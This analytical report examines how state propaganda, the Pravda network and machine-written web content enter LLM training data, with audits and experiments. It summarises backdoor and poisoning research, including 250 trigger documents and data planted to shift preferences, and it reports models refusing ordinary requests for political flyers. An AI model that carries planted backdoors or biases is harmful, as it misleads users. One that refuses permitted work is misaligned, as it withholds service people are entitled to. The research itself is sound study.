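The ideal experiment would train a large model many times, with and without state media, but that would cost far too much. In the third study, Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different kind of additional Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that followed a government script
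- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text

They then tuned every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama model, tuned in the same way, and chose the answer more favorable to China. If it chose a version's answers 50% of the time, that would mean the added text had made no difference.

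After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the answer more favorable to China almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the total was no more than 3.3 million tokens, which is very little by pretraining standards. All three kinds of text made the model more favorable to China, but scripted news had the largest effect.

The table summarizes the answers to one question after training on 64,000 examples.

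| Added Chinese text | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds the power. |
| Ordinary web text | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. |
| Other state-controlled news | No. China is a socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
| Scripted news | No. China is a democracy, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy". |

The researchers' other examples are less clear-cut. When they asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the version trained on ordinary web text answered yes without reservation and described a multi-party system, which China doesn't have. The version trained on other state-controlled news mentioned unfair rules, including a requirement that the government approve candidates. A small model's answer to any single question is erratic, so the average over 144 questions is better evidence than the table.

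The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favorable, not by how much. A model whose answers were all only slightly more favorable would score 100%, so the team also had GPT-4o judge separately whether each answer was positive about China. Scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers.

The effect carried over to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese in the training text, and weaker in Korean. Answers in English also shifted somewhat.

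Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The state text came last in training, and recent training text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The model also had little other Chinese text to balance the additions, whereas a commercial model is trained on a far larger and more varied supply. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the tuning instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers tune their models in many languages, so they may weaken the influence of state text without intending to.

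The team got similar results with a second open model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect isn't limited to Llama 2. But both models are small, and the researchers used a shortcut called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that state text can shift a model's answers and that scripted text shifts them more than other news does, but it doesn't measure how far state text has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

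### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with questions such as whether a given leader is a dictator or a given legislature is a "rubber stamp".

GPT-3.5 answered each question in both languages. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, compared the answers after translation into a common language, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries. The team had publicly registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

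They extended the test to more models, using 828 questions about six countries. GPT-4o judged the GPT models, and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models. The table gives the results for China.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favorable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company leaned toward China more consistently. In Chinese, several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. They showed no clear preference on questions about the United States and Britain. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation because Chinese state media often defend friendly authoritarian governments, but ordinary Chinese writers may share some of those sympathies.

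The fifth study used questions people had actually asked, rather than ones written by the researchers. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and another 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

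From a hand-checked sample, the team estimated that only 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. Nearly half of those ask for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, and about 30% ask for information or an opinion. Someone writing an essay for a Chinese school may want official phrasing, so a favorable answer may sometimes be welcome.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

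In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would supply much of the text in that language. Turkmenistan qualifies, but Spain would not, because most Spanish speakers live elsewhere. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

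The models tended to describe a country and its institutions more favorably in the national language than in English when the country's press was less free. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language. The pattern held with Spanish as the comparison language and with other measures of media freedom. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

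Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free categories, and they differ from Denmark or Finland in many ways besides press freedom. The index also measures something broader than state-written news. India, for instance, has a huge private press but is among the six countries with the lowest rating. A more direct test would compare the models' answers with the share of state media in each language's training data. Li and colleagues' figures for FineWeb-2 would allow at least a rough version of this test.

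The researchers also tested a case without propaganda by asking three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive various vaccines. The models mostly gave the American schedule, even where the national one differed. But among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, the models were more likely to give the official national answer when most of the language's speakers lived in that country. Text that a health ministry publishes for free may therefore influence models in much the same way as text from a propaganda department.

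### Could something else explain the difference?

People who write in Chinese may view China more favorably than people who write in English. A model could learn that difference without reading any propaganda. In the experiment with Llama 2, even ordinary Chinese text with state wording removed made the model more favorable to China, which suggests that some of this happens. State scripts therefore probably don't account for the whole gap in commercial models.

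The researchers reply that scripted news had a larger effect than either ordinary text or other state-controlled news. This is their best evidence that the scripts themselves matter, but they matched the two kinds of news by categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted set could still contain more stories about party meetings. Censorship has also removed some criticism of the government from the "ordinary" text, which makes it hard to separate public opinion from state control.

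The comparison across countries helps answer the objection that national pride explains the results. If it did, models should flatter Denmark in Danish about as much as they flatter Turkmenistan in Turkmen, and they don't. But newspapers in free countries regularly criticize their governments, so the difference could come from missing criticism as much as from added propaganda. Waight and colleagues treat censorship as part of state media control, so their general conclusion holds either way. The distinction still matters to developers, because deleting every state outlet from a corpus would not restore the criticism that censors removed.

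A model may also infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and answer more politely about the user's government. None of the six studies isolates this possibility. Researchers could test it by asking questions in English while telling the model that the user is from China.

Tuning after pretraining is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for commercial models. Developers may tune English answers more thoroughly, or the people who rate answers in different languages may have different political views. In the Llama experiment, every version received the same tuning, so tuning can't explain the differences among them. Outsiders can't run the same check on GPT-4o or Claude.

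Other work from 2026 suggests that models can favor restrictive governments without repeating their text. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, tested whether ten commercial models would write political criticism, such as protest flyers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

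Such large differences among models suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. A model that knew about such laws and was trained to be cautious could refuse even if its training data contained no state media. But refusing to write a flyer is different from calling China a democracy, so the Board's result doesn't account for the more favorable answers.

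Translation is a smaller concern. Translating an answer can change its tone, but the team had every pair judged in both languages and averaged the results. For the 37-country study, they also translated the questions into each language and back, and dropped languages in which the meaning changed too much. The Claude results in that study were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language, but the pattern remained.

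A language model judged the answers, but bias toward its own company's model can't create the gap between languages, because both answers in each pair come from the same model. The human raters' result for GPT-3.5 (75.3%) was also close to the automated one (72.6%), although the two tests used somewhat different questions. When the team used a sample of human judgments to correct the automated results for China and the other countries in that study, the estimates barely changed.

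### Do newer models still do it?

The models in the paper are old. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the human raters in November 2023, and even the 37-country study dates from early 2025. The team has since repeated the tests of memorization, of Chinese and English answers, and of press freedom with models that were current when the paper appeared in May 2026, and the main patterns persist.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases than the original five did. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them 256 tokens instead of 64, and searched the whole reply for the best match. They rescored the older models' replies with the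 same search, but those replies were shorter, so there was less text to search.

*Model Audit* put the 828 political questions to nine newer models in both languages and used a panel of language models as judges, so that the results would depend less on any one judge. Every model still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The *Cross-National Audit* again found that favorability fell as press freedom rose, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight line. That is very strong for data of this kind, but the strength of a correlation doesn't rule out other explanations for it.

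A comparison between languages also misses any influence that reaches both of them. *Cross-Model Audit* gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose answers favor China in English as well as in Chinese. Its gap between languages is small, although it is highly favorable to the government. The researchers therefore also compared models with one another, using a method called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each combination of model and language a strength *s*, chosen so that the probability of *i*'s answer being more favorable than *j*'s is

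*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A model with three times another's strength should give the more favorable answer 75% of the time. In an earlier comparison in the paper, GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-R1's answers about China more favorable than its own for 99% of the questions. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer and has to satisfy Chinese regulators, so this result can't be attributed to training data alone.

A developer could hide the gap between a model's answers in different languages without removing the influence of state media. A chatbot could translate every question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. Users asking in Chinese and English would then get the same answer, but any state influence on the model's English answers would remain.

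Chatbots that search the web may also give different answers in Persian or Chinese simply because they found different pages. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of AI answers about Iran in Persian, therefore records who runs and funds each website that a chatbot cites. The six studies concern what models learned in training, and a complete account of what users see would need both kinds of evidence.

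### Losing the source

A person who reads an article on Xinhua's website can see that the Chinese government published it and discount it, but if a chatbot gives the same argument in its own words, the user sees no publisher. Waight and colleagues warn about this laundering and compare it to a covert influence campaign.

Government-scripted text often loses its attribution before any AI company is involved. CCBot may find a sentence from a government script on a machinery manufacturer's website, with nothing to identify its author. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers argue that developers should disclose more about their training data. That would help outsiders measure the problem, but a list of websites wouldn't identify most of the scripted text, because little of it is on known government or news sites.

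Models lose the sources of propaganda and good reporting alike. The loss matters more for propaganda because its source is a reason to doubt it, while a careful newspaper's name is usually a reason to believe what it prints. An answer without sources therefore tends to make weak and strong claims look closer in strength than they are.

None of the six studies measured whether the models' answers changed anyone's mind. The researchers cite other experiments in which language models persuaded people, but a slightly more favorable description of China's legislature may have little effect on a reader who already has an opinion. They worry that governments, which have so far written propaganda for people, now have a reason to write it for models too.

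## Do propaganda networks aimed at crawlers get into training data?

Some of these networks' pages end up in Common Crawl, and probably in some of the training corpora built from it. The best-known example, the Pravda network, had about 40,000 English pages in the archive by November 2025. Openly Russian state media have far more text in the training data. Researchers have not yet been able to test whether any model learned from the Pravda network's pages.

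### Fifteen million copied articles

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French government's agency against foreign online interference, exposed a network of 193 websites that publish only copied material: posts from pro-Russian Telegram accounts, dispatches from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and notices from official websites. The oldest 147, dating from 2013 onward, are named after Russian and Ukrainian places. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 they launched five more for Western readers, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, with "pravda" in their addresses.

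"Pravda" is Russian for truth. The network has no link to the Russian media outlets of that name, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, or about 1,700 a day. The process was mostly automated and sloppy. In one French article, machine translation turned the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "The Column".

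VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), CheckFirst, a company that monitors the network, counts 15.05 million articles published between June 2023 and late October 2026 on 88 websites in 47 languages. The network published 6.8 million in 2025 and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026. It now adds about 18,000 a day.

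The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. It picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025, and found an average of 213.4 articles. Across all 97 sites, that is roughly 20,000 articles every two days, which gives the yearly figure. Many accounts, including Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), mistakenly report the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024.

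CheckFirst's totals leave only about 3 million articles for June 2023 through the end of 2024, so the real figure for 2024 must be lower than the American Sunlight Project's estimate of 3.6 million. But as a forecast for 2025, the estimate was too low by almost half. The American Sunlight Project warned at the time that its estimate was probably too low. Its random sample had missed the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

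Few people read these articles on the network's own sites. The five Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The newer American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. If it was already publishing at its January rate, it put out more than 50 articles for every visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

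### Evidence of intent

The American Sunlight Project concluded from this mismatch that the intended audience is probably automated. It coined the term *LLM grooming* for publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb it. It also considered two other motives that could coexist with this one. The operators may want to saturate the web so that their claims reach people and reference works, or to show readers the same claim in several places, since people tend to believe what they have heard before.

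The American Sunlight Project argues that crawlers are the main audience, largely because the sites serve people so badly. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. The operators make no visible effort to win readers, although other Russian operations have spent heavily on attracting them. The same English article may also appear on dozens of the network's sites, which is of little use to a reader but gives crawlers more pages to find. The group also notes that the operators began building the network in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

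These facts would also fit a cheap operation that wanted human readers and failed to attract them. A year earlier, VIGINUM interpreted the sites' search engine optimization as an attempt to reach a wide audience, and its report does not mention AI training. Its investigators found the French site at the top of Google's results for an obscure query about a Palestinian leader. The timing is also weak evidence that the network was aimed at AI, because the older sites worked in much the same way before ChatGPT existed, and the war is at least as good an explanation for the expansion into countries that support Ukraine. The operators also opened accounts on Telegram, X and Bluesky, which would be odd if they cared only about crawlers.

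In 2025, DFRLab said the network's purpose was to reach more people and get around sanctions. By April 2026, it considered the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of language models. Its later article adds evidence that the English site is easy for crawlers to explore, but a site built to attract visitors from Google would be too.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), writing for NewsGuard, said they had confirmed a deliberate effort to get into the data that chatbots retrieve. Their audit found chatbots repeating the network's false claims. This is evidence of the network's effect rather than its purpose, and it concerns live search more than training. NewsGuard's best quotation on intent, which Axios repeats, comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can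 actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that the idea was circulating among people close to the Russian state, but Dougan was not describing TigerWeb's plans.

The strongest evidence of intent concerns a different company, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the agency. One planning document, dated January 2026, covers a project aimed at Germany that had reportedly created 200,000 web pages. Its goals included editing 100 articles a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. Another proposal described a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian material inserted into the most-read pages.

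Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers told the reporters they believed the files were genuine. Baker and Bengani also used historical internet records to confirm that the 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address. The documents are less reliable as evidence of what was achieved. A contractor that depends on government money has a strong incentive to promise a lot, and it isn't clear what the agency meant by "training" a platform it doesn't own. But some of the work was carried out. Three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia appeared in January and stayed up until their hosting provider suspended them in June.

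It is therefore well established that some Russian operators want to influence chatbots, but the evidence that the Pravda network exists for this purpose is still circumstantial. The motive has little effect on what enters a training corpus, because a crawler collects pages written to attract search traffic as readily as pages written for language models.

### The April 2026 audit

In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the rise partly to the site's openness to crawlers and partly to Common Crawl starting to treat the domain as more important.

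Even so, Common Crawl has missed most of the site. CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English site by October 2026. The two counts are eleven months apart, but the crawler had probably collected well under a tenth of the site. DFRLab also found that the site was growing much faster than its archived part.

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. A base model has finished pretraining but has not been tuned as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave Llama the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original.

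| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without the article text | No |
| Press release on a Glassbridge-linked site | Page with the full text | Yes, almost word for word |
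| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages, nearly all added after November 2024 | Too recent to test |

RT is Russia's state-funded international broadcaster. Its January 2023 article promoted a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian influence operation. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of linked Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites presented as independent news outlets.

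The Glassbridge result depends on how the pages load. A script loads each news article after the page opens in a browser, and CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it saves an empty frame. The same limitation has the unintended effects of letting CCBot save articles from behind many newspaper paywalls and keeping this Chinese propaganda out of the archive.

The press release came from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster. It advertised a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, timed to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. The model also reproduced telephone numbers and web addresses from other releases on the same network.

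These tests can show that a text was in the training data but not which website it came from. Press releases go out to many sites, and the CGTN release also ran on PR Newswire, a large commercial distributor. Other sites may have copied the RT article. The model might therefore have learned both texts without training on any page from Glassbridge or RT.

The negative result for Doppelgänger is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as evidence that archiving alone doesn't guarantee that a model will train on a page. That is true, but the test can't show it, because models mostly memorize text that is repeated, and the RT article was in the archive at least 17 times. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger site, or Llama may have trained on all of it and learned its gist but not its exact wording.

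Researchers also could not learn anything about Pravda from this model, because its training data ends in December 2023, when the English site was six months old and almost absent from Common Crawl. A proper test needs a large base model trained on pages from 2025, and developers seldom release base models of that size. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore rests on evidence from RT and a press release, not from Pravda, the network that prompted the audit.

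### From the archive to a corpus

Developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects. Some remove propaganda deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for smaller European languages, reports that the model's developers excluded the Pravda network's domains before training. Other developers remove propaganda without looking for it, because their general filters discard so much of the crawl.

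In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss. They simulated planting short messages on ordinary web pages, then applied the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the pages whose extracted text contained a planted message, 5.5% passed every filter. Comparable pages without planted messages passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the message.

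At the 5.5% rate, about 2,200 of the 40,000 English Pravda pages would survive. The actual number would probably be higher, because that rate includes a filter for non-English pages, which wouldn't remove pages already in English. Without that filter, the same rates would leave about 5,400. News articles may also pass the other filters more often than the mixed pages in the study. A reasonable guess is that an unprotected English corpus would contain a few thousand Pravda pages.

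Removing duplicates should reduce the number further. An article that appears on dozens of the network's sites adds dozens of pages to the archive, but a developer that deduplicates each crawl, as FineWeb's did, would keep only one copy per crawl. The network therefore offers a model much less distinct text than its total of 15 million articles suggests.

Few people have looked for the network inside a filtered corpus. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus for 306 domains associated with the network and found 21,998 documents in the part rated high quality and 6,920 in the part rated low quality. Relative to each part's size, matches were about 15 times as common in the high-quality part, which Brandizzi takes as a sign that subtle propaganda gets past filters.

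A simpler explanation is that the list may have also matched legitimate newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, which quality filters would be right to keep. Ukraine has a respected news site called Ukrainska Pravda, and Slovakia has a national daily called Pravda. In the same search of Common Crawl, two-thirds of all the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and almost 880,000 matching documents were from 2020, three years before the first of the Western Pravda sites opened. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching Common Crawl documents as "hardcore propaganda". At that rate, fewer than 800 of the matching documents in Nemotron would be hardcore propaganda.

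### Covert pages and overt ones

Li and colleagues found about 8.3 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, roughly 200 times the 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The gap would probably be wider in a finished corpus, because the state media pages have already passed FineWeb's filters and the Pravda pages have not been filtered. But the state media pages accumulated over twelve years, compared with one year for the Pravda pages.

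A fairer comparison uses only recent pages. The mid-2025 crawl in FineWeb has about 350,000 English pages from state-controlled outlets of all countries. If about 18% of these came from Russian outlets, the same share as over the whole period, that crawl has roughly 63,000 Russian pages. A year of monthly crawls at that rate would hold about 750,000, nearly 20 times as many as Pravda added. Covert pages are still a small minority, but a larger one than in the first comparison.

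Much of the covert text is overt state media republished at another web address. According to CheckFirst, TASS and RIA Novosti are among the sources the Pravda network republishes most. A second copy may add little to a model already trained on the original. But a developer that has removed TASS by its web address could still take in its dispatches through Pravda.

The network's claims can also enter training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions. Some of these may appear in articles about Russian propaganda, but others are cited as sources for statements of fact. VIGINUM found that an editor had cited two Pravda articles in a French entry on a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after it was created. A sentence based on such a source enters training data as Wikipedia text, so filtering out a list of bad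 domains doesn't remove it.

The balance could be quite different in languages with less text online. The network's Serbian-language site published 1,112 articles in the 48 hours that the American Sunlight Project sampled, a rate of about 200,000 a year. FineWeb-2 has only 586,000 pages of Serbian in Latin script, though Serbian is also written in Cyrillic. DFRLab expects the network's influence to be greater outside English, but it counted only English pages. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that AI companies may not employ enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of their training data. A count of Pravda pages in Serbian, Slovak or Armenian would be more useful now than another count in English.

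### Are 250 documents enough?

DFRLab cites research showing that as few as 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of large models. If a few thousand Pravda pages survive filtering, they would far exceed that number, but the research, though sound, concerns a kind of behavior very different from a belief about Ukraine.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 training documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They wanted to create a *backdoor*, so that a model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

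They measured the result by perplexity, a standard gauge of how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

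Souly and colleagues showed that the success of this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models safer. The team found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they tuned a model to answer harmful requests only if a trigger followed them.

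None of these experiments tested changing a model's answers to ordinary questions about a disputed subject. A trigger phrase probably works with so few examples because it appears nowhere else, so the model isn't trained on any documents that follow it with something different. Crimea appears in many documents. If 100,000 of them describe the peninsula as annexed, 250 more that describe it as reunited with Russia would make up about 0.25% of the total, and the model would still learn from the other 100,000.

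A small number of documents could matter more for a claim that no one else has written about, such as an invented story about a minor politician. DFRLab makes a similar point about the biolabs story, which got little reporting from outside Russia. The backdoor experiments don't test whether a lack of other coverage has this effect.

DFRLab also says the damage to a model is permanent unless the developer retrains it from scratch, which is too strong a claim. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, though they didn't show that it would disappear.

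Graf and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from added material that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new sentences that favored the chosen company than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

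The added text shifted the models' preferences, by about as much in large base models as in small ones. Tuning the models to follow instructions removed most of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the larger ones kept less than 15%. This suggests that a finished chatbot would show less influence than its base model. However, these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a preference between two aircraft makers may be easier to change than an account of a war.

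If each of the Pravda network's 40,000 English pages contained 500 tokens and every page survived filtering, they would supply 20 million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, that is about 0.00013%, less than a seventh of the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested. On the same assumption about length, the 8.3 million pages from Russian state media would make up about 0.03%, well within the range they tested. This comparison still overstates the propaganda's likely influence, because all the text added in the experiment promoted a single preference, while Russian state media also cover subjects such as football, the weather and the price of oil.

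## What do content farms and paid promotion add?

Commercial websites add far more text to the web than propaganda agencies do, and language models now write a growing part of it. By August 2026, about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained text that a model had written or edited. Sites that contractors set up to influence chatbots are tiny by comparison. Chatbots have cited some of them in live search, but there is very little evidence that these sites have affected what any model learned in training.

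### What a page costs and earns

A content farm is a site that mass-produces cheap pages to attract search traffic or advertising. Advertising networks place ads on the pages automatically, so the owner doesn't need a sales staff or regular readers. If an article costs *c* to produce and earns *r* per thousand views, it breaks even after 1,000 × *c* / *r* views.

If ads pay $5 per thousand views, an article that a freelancer writes for $20 needs 4,000 views to cover its cost, while one that a language model writes for a cent needs only two. These prices are invented, but NewsGuard found that some machine-written sites do publish hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. At the invented prices, a site that published 300 articles a day and got 50 views on each would earn $75 a day. Those articles would cost $6,000 from freelancers or $3 from a model.

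At that price nobody checks the articles, and in some early ones the program identified itself as an AI.

NewsGuard knew of 49 such sites in 2023. NewsGuard (2026) reports more than 3,000 by March 2026, and its *AI Tracking Center* lists 3,006 in 16 languages. Software from Pangram Labs flags sites with a lot of machine-written text, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove the false positives. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that the count more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even 300 a month would add 3,600 in a year, more than the whole list, so either growth had recently sped up or the new software was finding sites people had missed.

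NewsGuard's list of 3,006 sites is certainly incomplete. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a separate count of more than 15,000 in French alone. If NewsGuard's sites averaged only ten articles a day, they would publish about 30,000 a day, compared with the Pravda network's 18,000.

A content farm funded by advertising has the same reason as a newspaper to ban AI crawlers, but it has much less to protect because it can replace an article for a cent.

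### How much of the web do models write?

Many ordinary sites also publish machine-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of text. It estimates that 22.9% to 24.4% of such pages in the latest archive were machine-written (95% interval). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

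AI detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, catches a share *s* of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share *e* of the human-written ones, the true share of machine-written pages is

(*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Visokay and colleagues estimated *e* using archives from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, so nearly every flag was a mistake. They estimated *s* from texts of known origin. Binoculars, one of their two detectors, caught only 15.1% of the machine-written text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English. Even after these corrections, their model estimates that about 2% of pages were machine-written in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Most of that 2% is probably leftover error, but it is small compared with 24%.

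| Pages in the August 2026 archive | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5% |

About four-fifths of the growth came from sites on the edge of the link network, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Their owners presumably wanted help describing what they sell. These pages are still subsidized text, because businesses pay for them to attract customers, but few could mislead a model about anything important.

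The 24% includes pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT, so the share among new pages must be higher. Visokay and colleagues cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles rose sharply and then held steady from early 2025 to early 2026. The share among all pages can still rise as new pages replace old ones.

They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local papers. A figure that low depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags human-written articles. To illustrate with invented error rates, if the detector caught 90% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the true share would be about 9%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the true share would be less than 5%. Liang and colleagues estimated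 in 2025 that up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases came from language models by late 2024.

### Marketing written for chatbots

Companies have long designed pages to rank highly in Google, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) is the equivalent for chatbots. Companies use it to get a page into the answer itself, because many users will never click on a link.

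Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 experiment. They gave a language model a question and the top five Google results, rewrote one of those pages in various ways, and measured how much of the answer drew on it. Adding statistics, quotations and citations raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords, an old SEO trick, did little. The model always received the rewritten page, so the experiment didn't test whether these changes make a page more likely to be fetched.

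Market Brew, a company that worked on a campaign for Israel, built an imitation AI platform to predict which pages AI systems would fetch. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the company found that AI systems were most likely to pick up well-organized pages with solid sources and a factual tone. Good journalism has the same traits, so a chatbot can't easily use them to tell a reporter's work from a publicist's.

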